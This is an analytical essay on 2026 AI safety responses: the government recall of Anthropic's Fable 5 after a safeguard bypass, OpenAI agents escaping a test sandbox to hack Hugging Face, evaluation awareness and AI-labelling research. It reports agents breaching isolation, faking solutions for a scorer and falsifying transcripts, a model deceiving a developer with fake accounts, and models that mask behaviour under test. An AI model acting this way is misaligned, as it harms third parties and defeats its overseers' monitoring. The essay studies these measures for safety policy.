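On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

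Under the order, Anthropic needed an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it blocked access to both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

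Anthropic says the bypass gave access to no capabilities that other models lacked. Fable 5 had found some software flaws and, in one case, had written code to demonstrate an exploit. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

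Officials seem to have worried less about those flaws than about what might come next. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's findings convinced them that people would soon unlock the model's more dangerous abilities. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also mentions reported fears of unauthorised Chinese access. Commerce Department export-control chief Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers later tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which the government had found inadequate, and agreed that both were extraordinarily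 strong.

Anthropic has the stronger argument about the reported bypass, because anyone with Amazon's report can check whether an older model finds the same flaws. The officials' forecast is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

The two sides also disagree about whether the recall was avoidable. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says Anthropic at first dismissed the problem and would do nothing, while a source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve it.

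### The stricter filter

On June 26 the government let a group of trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls fully. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The company expected it to flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. This would affect programmers, a much larger group than the biologists and security researchers who had complained about the original filters. The worst of the disruption lasted only until September, when Fable 5.1 introduced a looser filter.

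It is unclear how much protection the new filter gave in return. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws, according to Anthropic's own tests. If those tests are right, the filter barely limited what an attacker could do with the reported technique. It would be valuable only if the technique could also have unlocked harder tasks.

### Where the users went

A recall reduces misuse only if the people who lose access don't do the same things with another model. The evidence is indirect, because it consists of companies' shares of total use and does not follow individual users. The most cited figures come from OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to hundreds of AI models. *Quantitative Analysis*, an article on who gained from Anthropic's loss, used them to calculate weekly shares of tokens, the word fragments by which companies measure and bill AI use.

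| Week (shares in %) | Anthropic | GLM (Z.ai) | Four other Chinese companies | OpenAI and Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2–8 | 19.1 | 0 | 66.8 | 13.9 |
| June 9–15 | 20.7 | 0 | 67.6 | 11.6 |
| June 16–22 | 17.7 | 4.7 | 62.5 | 12.0 |
| June 23–29 | 17.6 | 6.7 | 59.1 | 11.8 |

The article concludes that Anthropic's share of traffic fell from 20.7 to 17.6 percent in two weeks and that most of the loss went to GLM, the open-weight models of the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. But the 20.7 percent comes from the week Anthropic launched Fable 5, and its share fell only 1.5 points from the week before the launch. Total traffic also grew by a third over the month, so Anthropic's models handled more tokens in the last week of June (5.63 trillion) than before the launch (about 4.6 trillion).

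The article's daily figures show that an older version of GLM, GLM-5.1, already handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2 percent of the total. The weekly shares seem to count only its successor, GLM-5.2, so GLM did not start from zero. The Chinese companies' combined share fell from 66.8 percent at the start of the month to 65.8 percent at the end, because losses at other Chinese companies, above all DeepSeek, outweighed GLM's gain. The listed companies' shares add up to almost 100 percent in the first two weeks but only 95 percent in the last, so the early figures may be slightly too high, which would make Anthropic's real loss smaller still.

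The daily figures also help separate the effect of the recall from that of GLM-5.2's release. In the three days after Fable 5 disappeared on a Friday night, GLM traffic fell to between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day, below its usual level. It jumped to 262 billion on June 16, when GLM-5.2 became available, and to 600 billion the next day. Users were evidently responding to the new model, although the recall may have made them keener to try it. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) quotes a social media post in which Z.ai, clearly hoping for that effect, wrote about frontier models that "can suddenly become unavailable".

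Vercel, an American company that runs a similar service for business applications, publishes its own usage data. Its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that within four days of launch, Fable 5 was receiving 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. Use of GLM-5.2, which was priced at about a fifth of Opus 4.8, grew roughly 50-fold between June 16 and the end of the month. Open-weight models rose from 11 percent of tokens in April to 29 percent in June, but much of that rise came before the recall. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) reports that DeepSeek alone rose from under 1 percent to 17 percent in May.

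Anthropic's share of the money customers spent through Vercel hardly changed. It fell from 65 percent in May to 61 percent in June, about the same as in April, and returned to 65 percent in July, when Fable 5 was back, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026).

Over a longer period, Chinese models have gained a great deal. *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026) reports that US models' share of OpenRouter traffic fell from about 70 to 30 percent in a year. It also reports that Anthropic had about 12 percent of the tokens by August but still took roughly half of the spending. Chinese models filled seven of the top ten places in a later OpenRouter ranking, though OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna came first. Price explains these gains better than an 18-day recall does, since a million output tokens cost $50 from Fable 5 and $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

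The recall probably drove few ordinary customers to Chinese models, because most people who had used Fable 5 for three days could return to the Claude model they had used the week before.

### When relocation cancels the benefit

Suppose a measure blocks N uses of a model, each of which carries a risk r_h at home. A share L of them reappears elsewhere, with a risk r_e per use. Total risk was N × r_h before the measure and is L × N × r_e after it, so the measure lowers total risk only if

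L < r_h / r_e

If each use is twice as risky elsewhere, the break-even point is L = 0.5, and the measure raises total risk when more than half of the blocked use moves. If use elsewhere is less risky than at home, the measure lowers total risk even when all of the blocked use moves.

The relevant L is the share of *dangerous* use that moves to another model. An accountant who goes back to Opus 4.8 adds nothing to the risk, but a criminal who has lost his best tool has a strong reason to look for another, and may have the skill to run an open-weight model privately. Most attackers could move while overall market shares stayed almost the same, so the OpenRouter and Vercel figures can't show that L was low.

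The two risks are also uncertain and depend on who was right in the dispute between Anthropic and the government. While Fable 5's filters held, an attacker's flagged requests went to Opus 4.8. Switching to GLM-5.2 would have given him a model with far fewer restrictions. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks, and the safety nonprofit SaferAI found that it refused none of the dangerous cyber or biology tasks in its test, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports. On Anthropic's account, r_e may well have been higher than r_h. But if Fable 5's filters had failed as broadly as officials feared, the attacker would have given up a much more capable tool by switching, and r_e would have been lower.

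### How far behind the substitutes are

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* calculates that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one overall in December 2026. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October estimate of six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3.

In its own tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old model on 70 short tasks. On a simulated attack against a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months old. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it had fewer simulations than short tasks. The lag behind closed models was six to ten months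 for most of 2025.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued during the recall that this progress had made it pointless to restrict the strongest closed models. That was premature, because closed models had made some of their largest gains in cybersecurity in April, so a lag of a few months could mean a large difference in ability. In July, US and UK government testers tried another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, on 41 hacking tasks. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which was the most severe outcome. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A weaker substitute can therefore carry less risk per use even when it refuses no requests.

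Whether the recall lowered risk depends on how likely the filters were to fail, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the risk per use is 1 for Fable 5 with working filters, 10 if they fail broadly, and 2 for an open-weight substitute, and that 90 percent of dangerous use moves to the substitute. The recall then raises risk from 1 to 1.8 if the filters would have held, and lowers it from 10 to 1.8 if they would have failed. It lowers expected risk if the chance of a broad failure during those weeks was above about 9 percent. Testers had spent thousands of hours on the filters without finding a universal jailbreak, so a lower estimate is easy to defend, but an official with one alarming report and a few hours to decide might understandably have chosen a higher one.

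Relocation can also outlast the recall. Andrew Bloster of the software-security company Black Duck told ITPro, in *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, that security leaders around the world are now wary of depending on models that can vanish from the market. Suppose that only 20 percent of the recalled models' use moves elsewhere, where it is twice as risky, and the rest stops. The recall then removes 60 percent of the original risk for 18 days. If 5 percent of the original use stays elsewhere permanently, the extra risk cancels that gain in about seven months.

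### What the recall achieved

The recall produced more testing and closer cooperation. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and faster reports of serious jailbreaks. It also began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's findings would presumably have scored low on added ability. A shared scale might therefore have led to a milder response, but companies can agree on one without a recall.

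The precedent may matter more. This was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Earlier that month, the president had set up a voluntary system for companies to show the government their models before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. On June 26, another developer initially limited the release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

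The legal precedent is much weaker. Export law covers the release of technology, but a customer who sends a question to Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the order's legal backing novel and uncertain. Mayer Brown notes that the same bureau had advised companies three times since 2009 that remote use of software is not an export. One customer sued but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the customer. The next company to receive such a letter could go to court and might win. Congress could remove the doubt by setting out clear legal powers in advance.

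The recall gained little time. AISI regards the open-weight lag as time for defenders to fix their systems before attackers get equally capable models without safeguards. The recall used up some of that time because it also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who were using it to find flaws. Those who regained access on June 26 had lost two weeks of a lead of perhaps four to seven months.

The recall was clearly not a no-regret measure. Anthropic and the government could have arranged most of its side benefits while the model stayed online, and customers around the world lost a product for more than two weeks. If the filters would have held, the recall was probably also worse than doing nothing. A less disruptive option may have been to use the existing fallback to send all security-related requests to Opus 4.8 while Anthropic trained the new classifier. Such a crude filter might have missed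 some attacks, but most users would have kept the model.

### A recall against an AI that seeks power

A recall would be much more useful in a hard-power takeover. A model that Anthropic had offered to hundreds of millions of people was shut down less than five hours after the formal order. If an AI began attacking computer networks through its customers' accounts, a government that could have it switched off that quickly might prevent great damage.

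A recall works only if the developer cooperates and still controls every copy. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, or one that has already copied itself to other servers. The June order would not have contained a hostile model inside Anthropic either, since it did not stop the company's American staff from using Fable 5. The timing was also unusually favourable, because few organisations depended on a three-day-old model. Shutting down one that had run hospitals and military logistics for a year would be far more disruptive, and officials might hesitate until it was too late.

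A recall would offer much less protection against an AI that took over mainly by persuasion. Officials acted in June because Amazon gave them a concrete demonstration. Months of slanted advice might never produce evidence that concrete, and the people who trusted the AI would oppose switching it off.

The way the government acted could even help such an AI. The government restricted the models by private letter, and Kessler said no review by other departments was needed. An AI that had won the trust of a few senior officials might persuade them to recall a safer competitor.

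## OpenAI's isolated tests and the pause that followed

Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's filter after the model had gone on sale. Developers prefer to learn what a model can do before they release it, so they let it try dangerous things in a *sandbox*, a computing environment cut off from the internet and from the company's other systems. In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents in a sandbox when they escaped and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI paused some of its training in response, and in September it shelved a model that had failed its safety tests.

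### Why the safeguards come off

OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, without the classifiers that screen customers' requests. According to its technical report on the incident, the classifiers would have blocked the model's attempts, so the test would have revealed little about whether the model could break into a computer network. The scores help OpenAI decide how strong the classifiers need to be when it releases the model.

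The sandbox is therefore the main protection when the model is least restrained. It is also hard to seal completely, because agents need to install ordinary software to do much realistic work. OpenAI's agents could reach an internal service that fetched software packages for them. Each such connection makes a test more useful but also gives the agents something else to attack.

Some testers did not isolate their tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI still gave models internet access as standard in its hacking tests that July, with the developer's filters off. AISI is a useful comparison because it had its own incident within days of OpenAI's disclosure.

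### The break-in

OpenAI's agents reached the internet on July 8. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, contacted Hugging Face to find out whether its data was affected. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19, connected it with the attack on July 20 and disclosed its role on July 21.

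By OpenAI's account, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also obtained passwords and keys, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator control of a research cluster. The company says its customers' data was unaffected. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

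OpenAI let in two outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

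Most of these agents were stuck. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fake a solution, but the attack did not improve their scores. They had already worked out answers that would probably have passed, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them.

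### Was the sandbox false security?

A barrier that fails creates false security only if people took more risk because they trusted it. Even then, OpenAI would have been safer without the sandbox only if the added risk outweighed the sandbox's protection.

The sandbox was certainly weaker than OpenAI believed. The company had tested it, but the agents combined several software flaws that nobody had known about. Such tests can easily mislead when very many agents share one sandbox. If each of N agents has an independent chance p of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is

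1 − (1 − p)^N

Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If a sandbox had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing against a single agent, to use an invented figure, it would have an 86 percent chance of failing at least once against 20,000. In July, one success was enough because the agents shared what they had found with each other.

It is less clear that trust in the sandbox made OpenAI careless, though some evidence suggests it did. The company already used monitors, AI systems that read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it did not run them on these tests. It adds that the monitors it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI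 made it after studying the incident and improving its detection of this kind of behaviour.

Staff also missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On June 27, an alert led responders to agents using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken over the package service completely. The responders took the service offline, closed the routes they knew about and let the tests resume on July 7, but the agents were back on the internet a day later.

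The quick restart looks like overconfidence in a repaired barrier, but poor internal communication could also explain it, because the leaders who handled the July 5 outage had not realised that agents were communicating. OpenAI says it based its controls on its understanding of the threat at the time. It has not said that anyone left the monitors off because they trusted the sandbox.

The outside investigation can't settle this because it did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident. *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, in The Indian Express, also reports that OpenAI dictated the investigation's terms. The account of the missed warnings is therefore OpenAI's own, although a company has little reason to invent failures that embarrass it.

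AISI's experience suggests that monitoring can be weak even when testers have no sealed sandbox to rely on. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* asks why AISI was testing internet-connected hacking models without better live monitoring four days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI can't have been relying on a sealed sandbox, because the models were connected to the internet.

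The evidence does not support the claim that OpenAI would have been safer without the sandbox. Let q be the harm that gets through a sandbox, as a share of the harm the same tests would do in the open, and let k be the factor by which trust in it multiplies the risks people take. The sandbox makes things worse only if

q × k > 1

A sandbox that stops nine tenths of the harm would have to make testers more than ten times as reckless to increase harm overall. Nobody knows either number for OpenAI, but tests that weren't isolated went badly too. In AISI's July tests, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent, and affected real people and organisations. At OpenAI, the 700 agents that carried out attacks were at most 3.5 percent of those launched. The models and tasks differed too much to compare the rates properly. Similar accidents happened at Irregular, a company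 that tests models for developers. Obsolete reports that Irregular gave models internet access by mistake, and that Anthropic later found three occasions on which its own models had begun hacking real organisations.

AISI's incident nevertheless did much less damage than OpenAI's. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI ran only 122 attempts, stopped the active ones within about an hour of a security alert, and has found no resulting harm. OpenAI had far more agents running and took over a week to notice that they had attacked someone.

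Apart from any effect on staff overconfidence, the sandbox may have made the agents themselves worse. On May 8, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach because OpenAI had blocked the internet. It tried to break into the package service. OpenAI later found that such probing was especially common when tools or internet access were missing, and that training had sometimes rewarded it, so blocked tasks were teaching models to look for ways around the restrictions. The remedy is to repair the tasks and reward agents for stopping when they are stuck, as OpenAI says it now does, and neither requires removing the sandbox.

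If OpenAI had run no hacking tests, its agents would not have attacked Hugging Face that July, but the company would have known less about what its models could do when it chose their safeguards. As with Fable 5's filter, whether isolation is no-regret depends on the baseline. Isolation does much better compared with unprotected testing than with no testing.

### What the response cost

OpenAI switched off ExploitGym and, on July 25, ended all work with the research model behind the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for completing tasks) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. On August 26, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI has not published a figure for what these measures cost, but it refers to "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

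Some of the usual drawbacks were small or were even benefits. The company moved staff to security, safety and alignment during the pause, so the work this displaced was mostly on making models more capable. Some of those staff were presumably repairing servers, but few can have been taken from more valuable safety work.

OpenAI lost some ground because of the pause. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, six days after OpenAI described its largest run as on hold. But the gap was short. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and two more GPT-6 models later that month.

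Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that OpenAI stopped again in September, temporarily halting training of its top models on tasks that involve external tools. A headline in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* links that halt to an agent that had bypassed internet restrictions. The July repairs had evidently not solved the problem, and a developer that intends to stop after every escape should expect repeated pauses.

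A week later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off", and that the model had become less inclined to give up on hard tasks. Customers want that persistence, but it was part of the problem in July, when the agents that worked longest on a task were the most likely to stray from it.

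OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. In December the security startup Gray Swan published its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of all the models tested, at 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios. That rate is still not negligible, since an agent with a thousand similar opportunities to cheat each week would cheat about eight times.

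The result does not show that the pause made the model more honest, because OpenAI says many of its improved alignment methods were in development well before July. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places between them, with Anthropic's best models at 4.1 percent, so a developer can reach a low rate without OpenAI's pause. The ranking also depends on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11 percent of the time on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The runner-up, which was not from OpenAI, cheated 39 percent of the time, so any OpenAI model in that comparison cheated at least that often.

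If the pause did help, OpenAI gained a commercial side benefit, since businesses want agents that stay within their instructions. But OpenAI could have done the same alignment work without stopping its training, perhaps more slowly.

The pause looks low-regret for OpenAI, because if the future turned out to be calm, the company would have lost a few weeks and some sales. The loss could be much greater if a careless rival used those weeks to take the lead. In September Anthropic's leaders urged AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed them. Each developer would lose much less by pausing if the others paused too.

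### Models that recognise a test

Test results can be misleading even if the sandbox never leaks, because a model may be able to tell that someone is testing it. This ability is called *evaluation awareness*. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways a model could exploit it. The model could underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, or behave more cooperatively than it would in real use. Either way, the developer would release a model that is more dangerous than it thought.

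UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 percent of cases. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and one that suspects a test may behave exactly as it would elsewhere, but testers can't assume that it will.

If testers see no misbehaviour in 1,000 independent runs, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate in such runs is below about 0.3 percent. If they trust only the 40 of those runs in which the model did not consider that it was in a test, the limit rises to about 7 percent. Even those 40 may be unreliable, because a model could recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

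Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos 5.2's own behaviour as low. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed, though he complained that such ratings ultimately rest on "vibes". The rating may well be right, but clean test results are weaker evidence for it than they would be if the model had never suspected it was being tested.

Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, if the model does harmful things only because it thinks they are part of an exercise. In AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model's reasons for thinking so were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Bad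 behaviour in a test is thus more informative than good behaviour, and they advise testers to treat it as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real.

Isolation probably makes this problem worse, because a puzzle on a machine with no internet connection looks much more like a test than ordinary office work does. Testers could make the setting more realistic by giving the machine internet access, as AISI did, but then any mistake can affect real people. A convincing imitation of the internet would avoid some of that danger, but it would take a lot of work to build.

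Monitors could make up for some of the weakness of sandboxes and tests, but they are becoming less effective too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The July agents had also begun to tamper with their own records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, but OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see.

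### Isolation against an AI that seeks power

Isolation is most useful against a hard-power takeover, because it limits what a model can attack while its developer finds out how dangerous it is. The July incident showed that a group of AIs could break into a well-defended company without human direction. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

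An AI that was trying to gain power would probably be harder to catch than those agents were, because it would have good reason to avoid attention and fool its human supervisors. The agents' messages overloaded the package service and caused an outage. Wijk and colleagues found that when the agents reasoned about falsifying records, they always aimed to fool the automated scorer and never a human. OpenAI could end the attack by stopping its test runs, but neither that nor a recall would work on a model that had already copied itself elsewhere.

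Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' warning that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Isolation also mostly ends when the developer releases the model, because customers want agents that can use the internet. After that, its value depends on what the tests revealed and whether the developer acted on it.

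Isolation at least keeps a model under test away from the public, which helps against a persuasion-led takeover. In AISI's open tests, Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a volunteer software developer into accepting malicious code, and one of the accounts posed as an independent reviewer. Another user spotted the trick and the developer refused, but a working sandbox would have prevented the attempt. Obsolete counts the incident among the first reported cases of AIs trying to deceive real people without instructions to do so.

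The same sandbox makes it difficult to learn how persuasive a model is, because it contains no real people to persuade. Testers can use simulated people, but Anthropic's use of them was one reason it could draw no firm conclusion from its own test of influence campaigns.

Isolation gives the staff who run the tests almost no protection from persuasion by the model. They read what the model writes, and they decide whether to open a connection, restart a run or recommend a release. A model that convinced them an alarm was false would not need to find a flaw in the software. On June 27 staff let a test continue after a real warning, although no AI is known to have tried to persuade them. An agent with a plausible explanation ready would have found it even easier to keep the test running.

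AI supervisors may be no harder to persuade. In July, an agent that doubted whether it should attack Hugging Face went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, though some others refused to take part. Hjalmar Wijk of METR told reporters that the AI models his team used to analyse the transcripts were "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed them.

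OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes it harder for an AI to persuade staff to continue a test, because leaving them in doubt is no longer enough. But people still have to apply the rule, and a model that had spent months earning its testers' trust might persuade them to relax it.

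## Labels and disclosure for AI-made persuasion

Filters, recalls and sandboxes all give weak protection against an AI that works by persuasion. The least disruptive measure aimed at persuasion itself is disclosure, which means telling people that a message comes from an AI or that a speaker is one. Disclosure doesn't block requests or take models off the market, so it should have few drawbacks. It is less clear that people will resist an AI just because they know it is one.

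### Labels, watermarks and the EU's rules

A visible label is a notice such as the words "AI-generated" under a picture. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself. In an image, the pattern is in the pixels. In text, it is a slight preference for certain words, which software can detect but readers can't. A record of origin is signed data attached to a file that lists the tool used to make the file and any later edits. Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn have adopted C2PA, a standard for such records.

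These marks are easily lost. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) explains that a screenshot is enough to lose a C2PA record. Paraphrasing can also remove a text watermark. The first draft of the European Commission's code of practice therefore combined visible labels with records and watermarks, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Draft Code Of Practice On AI Labelling And Transparency*.

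The EU's AI Act now makes many of these marks compulsory. Most of the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since August 2, 2026, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). A company that provides a chatbot must make sure users know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it. If a system was already on the market before August, its provider had until December 2 to add the marks. An organisation that publishes a deepfake must disclose it. It must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

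The rules can also apply to companies outside the EU that sell there, according to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Are Now Live*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, as Nation Thailand's *EU to enforce AI content labelling rules from August 2* reports. The exemption for reviewed text is reasonable for newspapers, but it means an AI that convinces an editor can reach the public without a label.

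### How strongly AI persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK talked with AI models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The average version moved people 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The paper estimates that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, and those who were initially opposed 26.5 points.

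Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The number of factual claims mattered much more. The most persuasive versions made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30 percent of these were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent for the average version.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against skilled persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. The AI out-persuaded the debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate test, the researchers gave participants a £1 bonus that they could donate to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a canvasser.

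When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on opinions was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans still had a detectable effect on donations.

These results show that AI has the basic skill a persuasion-led takeover would need, but they provide little evidence about whether such a takeover could succeed. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to a stranger for about 14 minutes and had almost nothing to lose by changing their minds. A minister deciding whether to give an AI control of a budget would be risking much more, and rivals would argue against the idea. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

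On the other hand, an AI adviser could talk to the same minister every day for years, so it would matter less that the effect of each conversation fades. Hackenburg and his co-authors list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question. An adviser could also wait for decisions that were nearly even and tip those, which might not require changing anyone's convictions.

### Does a label weaken the argument?

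*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Support was 0.11 points higher with the AI label than with no label (95 percent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6 percent believed it, so few could have overlooked it.

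This result is therefore consistent with a label removing up to about 18 percent of a message's effect (1.73 out of 9.74). A larger reduction is unlikely, at least for messages like these. The label called the AI an expert, which may have made it seem more credible, and the researchers chose policies on which few people had firm views.

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested a plainer label, which said that ChatGPT had generated a news article about universal basic income. Their participants were a random sample of 3,861 British adults. The label reduced the article's perceived accuracy by 4.1 percent of the scale and made readers less interested in the policy, but it did not significantly change their support for it. Readers seem to have absorbed the article's argument even though they trusted it a little less.

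*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label named an AI as the author. But a person can call an argument weak and still move towards its conclusion, which may explain why some earlier studies looked more encouraging.

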